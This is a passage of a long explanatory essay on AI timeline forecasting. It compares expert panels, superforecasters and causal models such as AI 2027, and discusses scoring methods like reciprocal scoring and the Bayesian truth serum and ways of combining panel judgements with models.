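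The revenue forecast was half the true figure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, also forecast much too little revenue, but she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high. The usual belief is the opposite, that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's practical value.

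The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Well-known individuals have often predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions, and by September 2026 it had resolved five. Only one came true, when an AI won a gold medal at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 failed. So did three predictions by company leaders for 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write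 90% of code, Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce.

Four of the five predictions failed, but that count doesn't distinguish events that come six months late from events that never come. It therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, readers should have expected it in six to eighteen months. Amodei's and Altman's predictions fit this rule fairly well. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September 2025 and, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, over $2.5 billion by early February 2026. Hinton's prediction doesn't fit, because its deadline passed five years ago.

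The predictions in the ledger were also chosen for their prominence, and they are probably bolder than most. The State of AI Report, an investor's annual review, grades all of its own predictions. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. None of these lists can show calibration unless the predictions came with probabilities, because whether a 48% success rate is good depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made.

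Most forecasters, including the panels and Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A sharper test will come in 2030. Wladawsky-Berger reports that LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment to grow 2% by then, while some industry leaders predict overall unemployment of at least 10–20%.

### Whether models beat panels

The AI 2027 scenario is the best evidence in favor of causal models. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a development it placed a year after publication would take 16 months. The scenario's overall error was much smaller than LEAP's on programming or the AI Impacts respondents' on mathematics.

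The 70–90% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, and it depends on how the project averages and what it includes. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averaged over categories of prediction and put the pace at 58–66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project preferred to average over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power.

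By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had dropped some older predictions. One was that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it actually reached 74.5%. Dropping such a slow result raises the average, so the increase may not all reflect faster progress. Some of the dropped predictions about computing power had been close to schedule, and dropping those would lower the average.

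The time-horizon result also depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the project originally published, which contained an error.

AI 2027 was more accurate about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Its prediction of $38 billion for September 2026 was too low, compared with about $65 billion at Anthropic. Its worst error was predicting that the public would become much more concerned about AI. It also wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

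A fair comparison is difficult because no panel answered exactly the same questions at the same time, though the 2025 survey comes closest. Both it and AI 2027 overestimated SWE-bench scores, but AI 2027's revenue forecast was much more accurate than the survey's. Most entrants in the survey expected fast progress but shared no model, and their benchmark forecasts were good. AI progress sped up during this period, so anyone who expected it to be fast looks accurate, whether or not they used a model. Cotra's 2020 model had a causal structure but did not forecast such fast progress, and its median date for transformative AI was 2052.

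The AI Futures forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress, even with a model. They moved their dates later during 2025, just before progress sped up. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their August forecasts had also nearly ruled out the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

Selection could explain part of AI 2027's success. If twenty groups publish scenarios with very different speeds, one will probably come close by luck, and people will remember that one. A similar forecast, an essay that predicted AGI by 2027, has a more mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one as wrong, which was that openly available models would fade.

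The choice of questions may also exaggerate how much the panels underestimated AI progress. Researchers build benchmarks that current models fail, so scores have a lot of room to rise, and companies then work to raise them. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies have the job of improving SWE-bench scores. Such surveys include fewer tasks that nobody optimizes for, and on some of these, forecasters expected success too early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but none could in 2023.

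### From benchmark errors to the date of AGI

LEAP's panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, but past forecasting errors don't show how much to correct its AGI date. In 2026 the panel's median date was 2050, 24 years away. The December 2024 survey overestimated the wait for a famous mathematical result about 17-fold, and the same correction would put AGI in 2027. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too slow by a factor of about five, which would put AGI around 2031. Use of AI at work has stayed close to the panel's forecast, which would leave the date at 2050.

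When AI masters easily tested tasks earlier than expected, how far a panelist should move a late forecast depends on how she arrived at it. Her date combines an estimate of when AI will master those tasks with an estimate of how much longer it will take to outperform professionals at nearly all their non-physical work. Suppose one panelist expects AI to master the tasks in 2035 and adds 15 years, while another expects this in 2028 and adds 22. Both answer 2050. If AI masters the tasks in 2027, the first should move to 2042 and the second only to 2049, unless they also change their estimates of the remaining gap.

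Epoch AI found some evidence that many people with late dates resemble the second panelist. In the 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with earlier dates did tend to forecast higher benchmark scores. But some people with very late dates, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, mainly doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward AGI, so high scores give them little reason to expect AGI sooner.

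The gap between test scores and useful work matters most for those people. In mathematics the gap was tiny, and smaller than Todd had expected, since AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in the same month that it solved a Millennium problem. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and AI can practise on problems with definite answers. Most professional work offers less of this feedback. Fast revenue growth suggests that AI is becoming useful in other fields too, although customers can pay for a tool that helps employees long before it can replace them.

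Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, so the results are little help in choosing whose long-range forecast to trust. That finding concerns risks rather than dates, and most of the questions were not about AI.

It is reasonable to move a panel's AGI date earlier after these misses, because at least some members' dates must have depended on slower progress in tests. How much earlier is a matter of judgement until broader questions resolve. The tournament's next group of questions is due to resolve in 2030. They include labor-force participation in rich countries, the share of US GDP from software and information services, and whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that last outcome a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

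## Testing forecasts whose outcome is not yet known

Questions about benchmarks and revenue that have already been resolved test a panel's date for AGI only indirectly. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge or reward a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Most of these methods measure agreement, honesty or consistency, and a forecast can score well on all three and still be wrong by decades.

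### Why a date for AGI is hard to test

AGI will arrive at most once, and one arrival is weak evidence of who forecast best. Suppose one panelist gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2035 and another gave it 2%. If it arrives that year, the outcome favors the first panelist by only 2 to 1. A year without AGI is even weaker evidence. If one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving next year and another gives it 1%, a year with no AGI favors the second by only 99 to 95.

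Feedback also comes too late to learn from. A researcher who answered "2047" in 2023 may retire before she finds out whether she was right. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why old forecasts are little help. Many were too vague to judge later. Others were precise but can no longer be checked, for example because a government agency stopped measuring the quantity reliably. Forecasts of AGI could also prove too vague to judge, since people disagree about what would count.

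Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose AGI would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody published a forecast, but governments respond to a published forecast with measures that cut the chance by four percentage points for every ten points in the forecast. If a panel published 60%, the true chance would fall to 36%. The only figure that would stay correct after publication is about 43%, because 60 − 0.4 × 43 is roughly 43. Forecasts of early arrival can also raise the chance by attracting investment. If 2035 passed without AGI, it would be hard to tell whether the panel had been wrong or governments had acted on its forecast.

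The AI Futures forecasters avoid part of this problem by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, but if one happens, nobody can score their dates. Forecasts that assume such a condition can also mislead. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with mask mandates. A forecaster who thinks mandates save lives may still predict more deaths in a year with a mandate, because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. Similarly, governments are most likely to slow AI down when AGI looks close, so the futures without a slowdown include many in which progress was disappointing. The paper proposes asking instead what would happen if someone imposed the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged.

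### How well people judge the distant future

In his best-known study, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts that mostly resolved within five years. Specialists struggled to beat either people from other fields or a simple extrapolation of how often such events had happened before. Forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened.

Superforecasters later did much better, but on questions that suited them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organizers of the original tournaments chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions, the winning program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Nobody had tested whether its methods also work for rare disasters. Many forecasters put the probability of AGI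 by 2050 well inside the 10–90% range, so for AGI dates the main untested question is whether the methods work over such long horizons.

The best direct evidence on long horizons comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could fully score only in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The 13 forecasters in the 1988 group and the 34 in the 1997 group judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years.

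| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that changed within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score, all horizons | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score, all horizons | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the other forecasters. At 10 and 25 years they also beat a rule that assigned every country the true average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the others, although both groups beat the same rule. As the horizon lengthened, error grew about 2.5 times as fast for border forecasts as for nuclear ones. Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years, probably because many of the differences between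 forecasters at that range were random error.

People can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead, and averaging their answers can help. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the samples were tiny. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well people ranked the cases. Given one randomly chosen country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that didn't, a specialist would have assigned the first a higher probability about 97% of the time, and a generalist about 89%. The article suggests that most of the questions were easy, that the participants were unusually good, or, most likely, some of both.

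The task also differed from forecasting AGI. A forecaster could score well by recognizing that Pakistan was more likely than Sweden to acquire nuclear weapons, without knowing when Pakistan would test a bomb. An AGI forecaster has only one case, and the whole difficulty is predicting when AGI will arrive.

### Rewarding agreement with another skilled group

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to work hard on a question that nobody can settle. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups and pays each person more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully and come close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

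The method can reward forecasters for agreeing on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. All three could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. The two low-effort outcomes become unstable if everyone knows that at least one participant will do the serious modeling, and that others who do it will reach the same answer.

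The first condition may hold for AGI, but the second looks doubtful, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree by decades. Published medians make the loophole worse, because a forecaster who must guess what another group will say can copy the latest Metaculus or LEAP figure.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average:

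answer = (α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from others) / (α + π)

α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize. The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so she expects others' answers to center on her own estimate and reports it honestly. But suppose she expects AGI in 2035 and knows that the other group will probably say 2050. If π is four times α, her best answer is 2047. A bigger prize would pull her answer even closer to 2050, whether or not the other group is right. If both groups are 15 years too late for the same reason, they can still agree perfectly and win every prize.

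Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster who knows a fact that the others don't would earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large team somebody else will probably find the same fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This reply is reasonable for an obscure foreign article, but much less so for confidential results that an AI company's employee knows and outsiders have almost no chance of seeing.

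Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61).

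The experiment shows that a prize for agreement can motivate people almost as well as a prize for accuracy. But the questions resolved within four weeks and participants could look up current values, so a superforecaster panel's median was a good stand-in for the truth. Nobody knows whether it would be for AGI dates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using such measures of agreement to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which seems right.

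### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Reciprocal scoring penalizes a person who knows that her view is unusual. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring rule meant to remove that penalty. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The main part of her score is

log(actual share giving her answer / average predicted share)

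where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose researchers answer a survey on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 and predict how the others will answer. On average, they predict 25% "yes" and 75% "no", but the actual split is 40% "yes" and 60% "no". Each "yes" scores log(40/25), or 0.47, and each "no" scores log(60/75), or −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, despite being the minority answer, because it is more common than the researchers predicted.

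The rule encourages honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose everyone knows that either 20% or 60% of researchers privately expect AGI by 2040, and considers the two equally likely. A researcher who expects it herself should think 60% is three times as likely as 20%, which gives an expected share of 50%. One who doesn't expect it should put the share at about 33%. The first researcher therefore believes that most people underestimate how common her view is. If everyone else answers honestly, she can expect to score about 0.11 for saying yes and −0.19 for saying no, while the second researcher can expect a higher score for saying no.

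*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the scoring rule by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. The rule heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them answer more truthfully.

But those participants knew whether they recognized a name, whereas a researcher doesn't know when AGI will arrive. The rule rewards her for reporting what she believes, even if she is wrong. If many researchers have privately drawn the same wrong conclusion from a misleading benchmark, their answer can be surprisingly common and score well. The rule would be more useful against dishonesty, for example if company leaders exaggerate to raise money or academics hide early dates to avoid ridicule. Its guarantee also requires respondents to have started with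 the same assumptions about how opinions are distributed, which is unlikely for AGI.

### Letting a panel settle the question

With intersubjective resolution, a panel's later verdict, not a direct observation, settles the question. LEAP's AGI question works this way, and so does the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's question about what Nick Bostrom will say. This method avoids arguments over whether a system met a particular definition and lets researchers score the forecasts.

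The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the panel's judgment as well as AI progress. A panel impressed by demonstrations might declare AGI too early, and forecasters who foresaw that mistake would get the best scores. On LEAP, panelists also forecast what their own panel will say, so someone who predicted rapid progress could later help her forecast come true by voting that progress had been rapid.

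One of LEAP's first questions shows how easily people can misread such forecasts. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

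In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the rapid scenario could be the best match of the three without having happened. Bouchard later added that a share of panelists isn't a probability. A forecaster who expects 30% of the panel to choose a scenario should answer 30% whether she is 51% or 99% sure of that share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

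titotal, who had earlier criticized the AI 2027 model, worked out how much this matters. In a simplified version of titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule, and it differs from her real probability of 23% under both of the rules considered here. LEAP penalizes squared errors, which makes her best answer 36%. If it penalized absolute errors instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case.

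Reversing the same arithmetic, if an expert with this opinion of the panel answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. If she instead expected the panel to be unanimous and always right, it would be 23%. The headline figure could therefore be badly misleading, and nobody can recover the experts' own probabilities without knowing what they thought of their fellow panelists.

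Some respondents may not have answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. titotal therefore thinks the answers will always be hard to interpret.

The institute corrected its report and its post, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, saying that it wants to score panelists in 2030 and that a forecast of the whole panel's answers can be more useful than one stubborn person's opinion. It also said that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding separate, scorable questions about the panel. That would keep the institute's test and also show what experts believe about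 AI.

LEAP's 2026 AGI question avoids this confusion, because it asks for a probability instead of a share.

### Whether revisions are predictable

Researchers can also check how forecasts change, without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 but is sure that next year's news will raise her estimate to 50%. She should say 50% today. A rational forecaster can expect her estimate to move, but the possible rises and falls must balance. For example, she might expect it to go to 45% or 15% with equal probability, since these average 30%. In symbols,

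expected value of p(next year), given what she knows now = p(now)

If her forecasts keep moving in the same direction, she may be responding too slowly to what she already knows.

The survey and Metaculus dates have moved much earlier since 2016, which looks like such a pattern. The case is stronger because years without AGI should push the dates later. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. At the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2040 is 51%. After a year without AGI, that chance falls to 49%, and it keeps falling until AGI arrives, when the chance jumps to 100%. But researchers' median date for HLMI moved fourteen years earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

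But nearly all of that change came after 2022, around the time ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. That was one big surprise rather than a steady drift, and rational forecasters are sometimes surprised. The Metaculus date also made its big move in a single year, to July 2023. It then moved slightly later, so a bet in July 2023 that it would keep moving earlier would have lost.

A single series of forecasts can prove little about whether the forecasters are rational. The superforecasters' estimate of the chance of AGI by mid-century rose from about 21% in 2022 to about 40% in 2026, though the questions differed somewhat. A rational forecaster who starts at probability *p* can have up to a *p/q* chance of ever reaching a higher probability *q*. For a rise from 21% to 40%, that maximum is about 52%, so a rise like this is no sign of irrationality.

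*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turned the same principle into a formal test. It measures movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*). For a rational forecaster, total movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. If she starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, her expected movement is 0.25. Her movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, since otherwise the average would be above 0.25. The superforecasters' rise from 21% to 40% is a movement of only 0.04.

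A single path with very little movement can't fail the test either. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so a rational observer's estimate of his chances rises a little every day that he avoids one. If he never makes a gaffe, every revision is upward even though the observer was rational throughout.

Median dates are harder to test than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however much it swings, could be very likely for a rational person in some circumstances. To test such a sequence, an analyst would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was. Median years needn't even follow the balancing rule, because that rule applies to probabilities and means.

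A group's average forecast can also move predictably when every member is rational. In the earlier example, three people each reach 70% from a separate piece of evidence, and their average rises to 93% once they share what they know. Someone who knew how their information was divided could have predicted the rise. A drifting median may therefore reflect slow sharing of information rather than bad reasoning.

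A stronger test would follow the same people over many questions and several years, and check whether the direction of each revision predicts the direction of the next. Augenblick and Rabin applied their own test to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than rational updating allows. Those forecasters revised too much, whereas AI panels are suspected of revising too little, but the test isn't designed to catch steady drift. LEAP's standing panel is well suited to a test for drift, though the test would need several years of data because one surprising model can move the answers to dozens of AI questions at once.

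### Checking answers against each other

Some forecasts contradict each other, and researchers can detect this without waiting for the outcome. The chance of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035, and an event can't be likelier than another event it requires. The best-known such contradiction is the gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation. These checks should use individual answers where possible, since a group's medians can contradict each other even when no member's answers do.

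Some checks need an extra assumption. If a risk stays the same from year to year and each year is independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

where *f* is the chance in one year. A 1% annual chance becomes 63% over a century. People who simply add the years get 100%, and people who ignore the length of the period stay near 1%.

Tetlock and colleagues applied this formula to the forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The forecasters' 10- and 25-year answers differed by about 8 percentage points on average from what the formula gives for their 5-year answers, and by 10 from what simple addition gives. Most forecasters whose 5-year answer was 10% or more raised their later answers too little. The proliferation specialists' answers were the closest to the formula and also the most accurate.

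A constant risk is a poor assumption for AGI. If a forecaster gives 10% for the next five years, the formula would give 41% for the next 25. She can give 70% without contradicting herself, because she may expect research to speed up. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, without showing which. Passing every check proves even less, since a forecaster who gives AGI a zero chance in every year would pass too.

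### Whether accurate forecasters see the distant future differently

So far, people with good short-term records mostly don't hold distinctive views about the long term, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in the 2022 tournament and Epoch AI found in the 2025 survey. If they did, those views might deserve extra weight.

Tetlock and colleagues found the same pattern over a much longer period. In 1997 they also asked how likely nuclear weapons were to be used in combat. Proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years and the others gave it 18%, and the specialists scored better when it didn't happen. But the two groups nearly agreed about the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and the next 100 (40% and 42%), so knowing which group had been more accurate didn't help anyone choose between their long-range forecasts.

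The specialists' better score also depended on the outcome. If someone had used a nuclear weapon in combat before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on the question would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

Yearly scoring of AGI forecasts would have the same weakness. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 1% chance every year and another gives it 10%. The first does better by about 0.01 on the Brier score each year without AGI, and the second does better by 0.17 in the year it arrives. If AGI arrives after ten years, the second forecaster will have the better total, despite trailing every year until then.

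## Combining panel judgements with causal models

A reader who has seen both LEAP's median of 2050 and the AI Futures forecasters' 2027 can combine panels with models instead of choosing between the two figures, but first needs to know what each figure already includes.

Forecasters publish three kinds of number. A model's output is the date or probability that follows from its equations and the inputs the forecaster chose. Her independent impression is what she believes based on the evidence she has weighed herself, setting aside other people's views. Her all-things-considered forecast is her final probability, after she has allowed for mistakes in the model and for the views of people who disagree with her. Suppose her model gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035. She suspects that it leaves out some obstacles, so her own impression is 55%. Then she learns that a panel she respects gives 20%, and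 she settles on 40%, so it would be a mistake to quote the 70% as her forecast.

### How the AI Futures forecasters depart from their model

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, explains how each forecaster got from the model's output to a final forecast. With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, intuitively weighing reasons for later and earlier dates. For example, poor judgement or misaligned behavior might start to limit how useful AI is for coding even as its technical skill grows, but investment was running ahead of the model's figures.

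Eli Lifland also moved the date later, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had done this before. The AI 2027 model had put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's final median was 2030, and by August 2026 Lifland thought 2030 looked more accurate. Less than three months later, in November, Lifland and the other authors said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, in 2027. If they are right, December 2028 was already too late and the adjustment made the forecast worse, because adding time for unknown problems only helps if the model's hidden errors make its dates too early.

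Daniel Kokotajlo changed his model's output by only a month, but his inputs already reflected other people's opinions. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that coding uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, thought growth was slower. In the simple version of the uplift calculation, changing the doubling time from 3.5 to five months moves the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from about November 2027 to May 2028. His model's output is therefore not an independent impression, and averaging his date with Lifland's counts some of Lifland's opinion twice.

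A forecaster can also make adjustments inside the simulation, where other people can see and change them. The model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production, which would shorten the wait between an Automated Coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Halstead therefore randomly assigned each simulated future a cap on that wait of two, five or ten years, or no cap. In a quarter of the futures, Halstead also set a minimum of six months, because real research has steps that nobody can rush.

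By November the model had badly underestimated the recent speedup, so Lifland and colleagues used five simpler calculations alongside it. One extended Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI had automated, which gave an estimated arrival date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

To explain their Automated Coder dates, the three August forecasters cite the views of close colleagues and flaws in the model. They don't mention the large panels that expect AGI decades later, so a reader who finds those panels informative has to factor in their estimates herself.

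### Weighting each source by trust

The most direct way to combine sources is to take a weighted average. Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to do this for its review of timelines. They judged how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely each person or panel was to be well calibrated on this problem. The figures are old, mostly from 2022.

| Source | Average weight | Chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 |
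|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | **27% combined** |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 47% |
| Davidson's reference classes | 28% | 11% |
| Past jumps in economic growth | 16% | 8% |
| Count of insights still needed | 3% | 8% |
| Copying a human brain | 3% | 25% |
| **Judgements** | | **57% combined** |
| Samotsvety forecasting team | 40% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 17% | 60% |
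| Holden Karnofsky's personal forecast | 12% | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 40% |

For the models, Epoch AI treated each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions are true:

P(AI by 2050) = Σ P(model *i* is right) × P(AI by 2050 if model *i* is right)

Epoch AI scaled the weights to sum to 100%, so using the formula means assuming that one of the five models is right. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that all five are wrong needs another source for that half of her forecast. She could use the judgements, which would make her overall forecast 42%, the average of 27% and 57%.

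Epoch AI kept the models and the judgements separate. It described the models as roughly a starting point and the judgements as closer to a final opinion, since people may already have taken models into account. Cotra is the clearest example of this overlap, because the table includes both her model and her personal forecast. The staff member who gave her model the most weight (83%) also gave her forecast more weight than any colleague did (47%).

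The result also depends heavily on who sets the weights, even among colleagues at one organization who had read the same review. One person gave Cotra's model a weight of 14%, the lowest anyone gave it, and another gave it 83%. A rough calculation gives a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2050 with the first person's weights and about 41% with the second's.

### Asking a panel for a model's inputs

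A panel can also supply a model's inputs. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters answered questions about computing prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their median answers into Cotra's model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
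| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The tournament had no question about how much computation it takes to train a transformative system, so Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates for that. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance that a developer could afford enough computation was about 3% by 2030 and 20% by 2050. Cotra's own inputs gave 8% and 46%.

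Spending growth explained more of the gap than any other input. At the superforecasters' rate, the most expensive training run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. Part of the disagreement over dates therefore comes from a disagreement over spending, which people can check much sooner. By 2023, Epoch AI estimated that the largest run had cost $60 million, well above the $35 million that superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Some participants had also used outdated hardware figures and unknowingly forecast that computation would cost more in the future than it already did. Generalists may be no better at forecasting a model's inputs than at forecasting AGI.

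The superforecasters also answered more direct questions about AI, and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares those answers with the model's results. The table adds a second model, Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates the training requirement from scaling laws (the measured relationship between computation and performance) instead of from biology. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* runs this second model with the panel's answers on spending and algorithms.

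| Source of the superforecasters' figure | 2030 | 2050 | 2070 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their inputs in Cotra's model | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Their inputs in the Direct Approach model | – | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Asked whether Nick Bostrom will say AGI exists | 1% | 21% | – | 75% |
| Asked about AGI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change | – | – | 13% | – |
| Asked about transformative AI, defined as world output growing over 15% in a year | – | – | 3.75% | 3% |

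Cotra's model almost matches the Bostrom answer for 2050, but its probability for 2070 is nine times the panel's direct answer about transformative AI. Much of that gap may come from how transformative AI was defined. Cotra meant AI with an impact like the industrial revolution's, and a forecaster can expect that without expecting the world economy to grow 15% in a single year. Some of the direct answers were also careless, since the panel's median probability of such growth is lower by 2100 (3%) than by 2070 (3.75%).

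Switching to the Direct Approach model nearly doubles the 2050 figure, even though the panelists' judgements stay the same. Both results are modelers' forecasts with some of the numbers replaced, not the panel's own forecasts, and Hadshar thinks the participants would probably reject Cotra's assumptions.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed asking experts for a different input, the progress they have seen themselves. In *AI Progress Estimate*, from 2012, he asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. Typical answers were 5–10% of the distance. At a constant pace, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years.

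This question is appealing because experts know their own field's history better than they know the future. But turning the answers into a date takes strong assumptions. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* lists the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. The assumption that progress continues at a constant pace has proved even worse. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way in twenty years, which implies another eighty, but ChatGPT came out nine years later. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress in language at only 10% but said it had clearly sped up in the previous five years. A model with a changing rate of progress could use that observation, which a linear extrapolation leaves out.

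### Asking what would change a forecast

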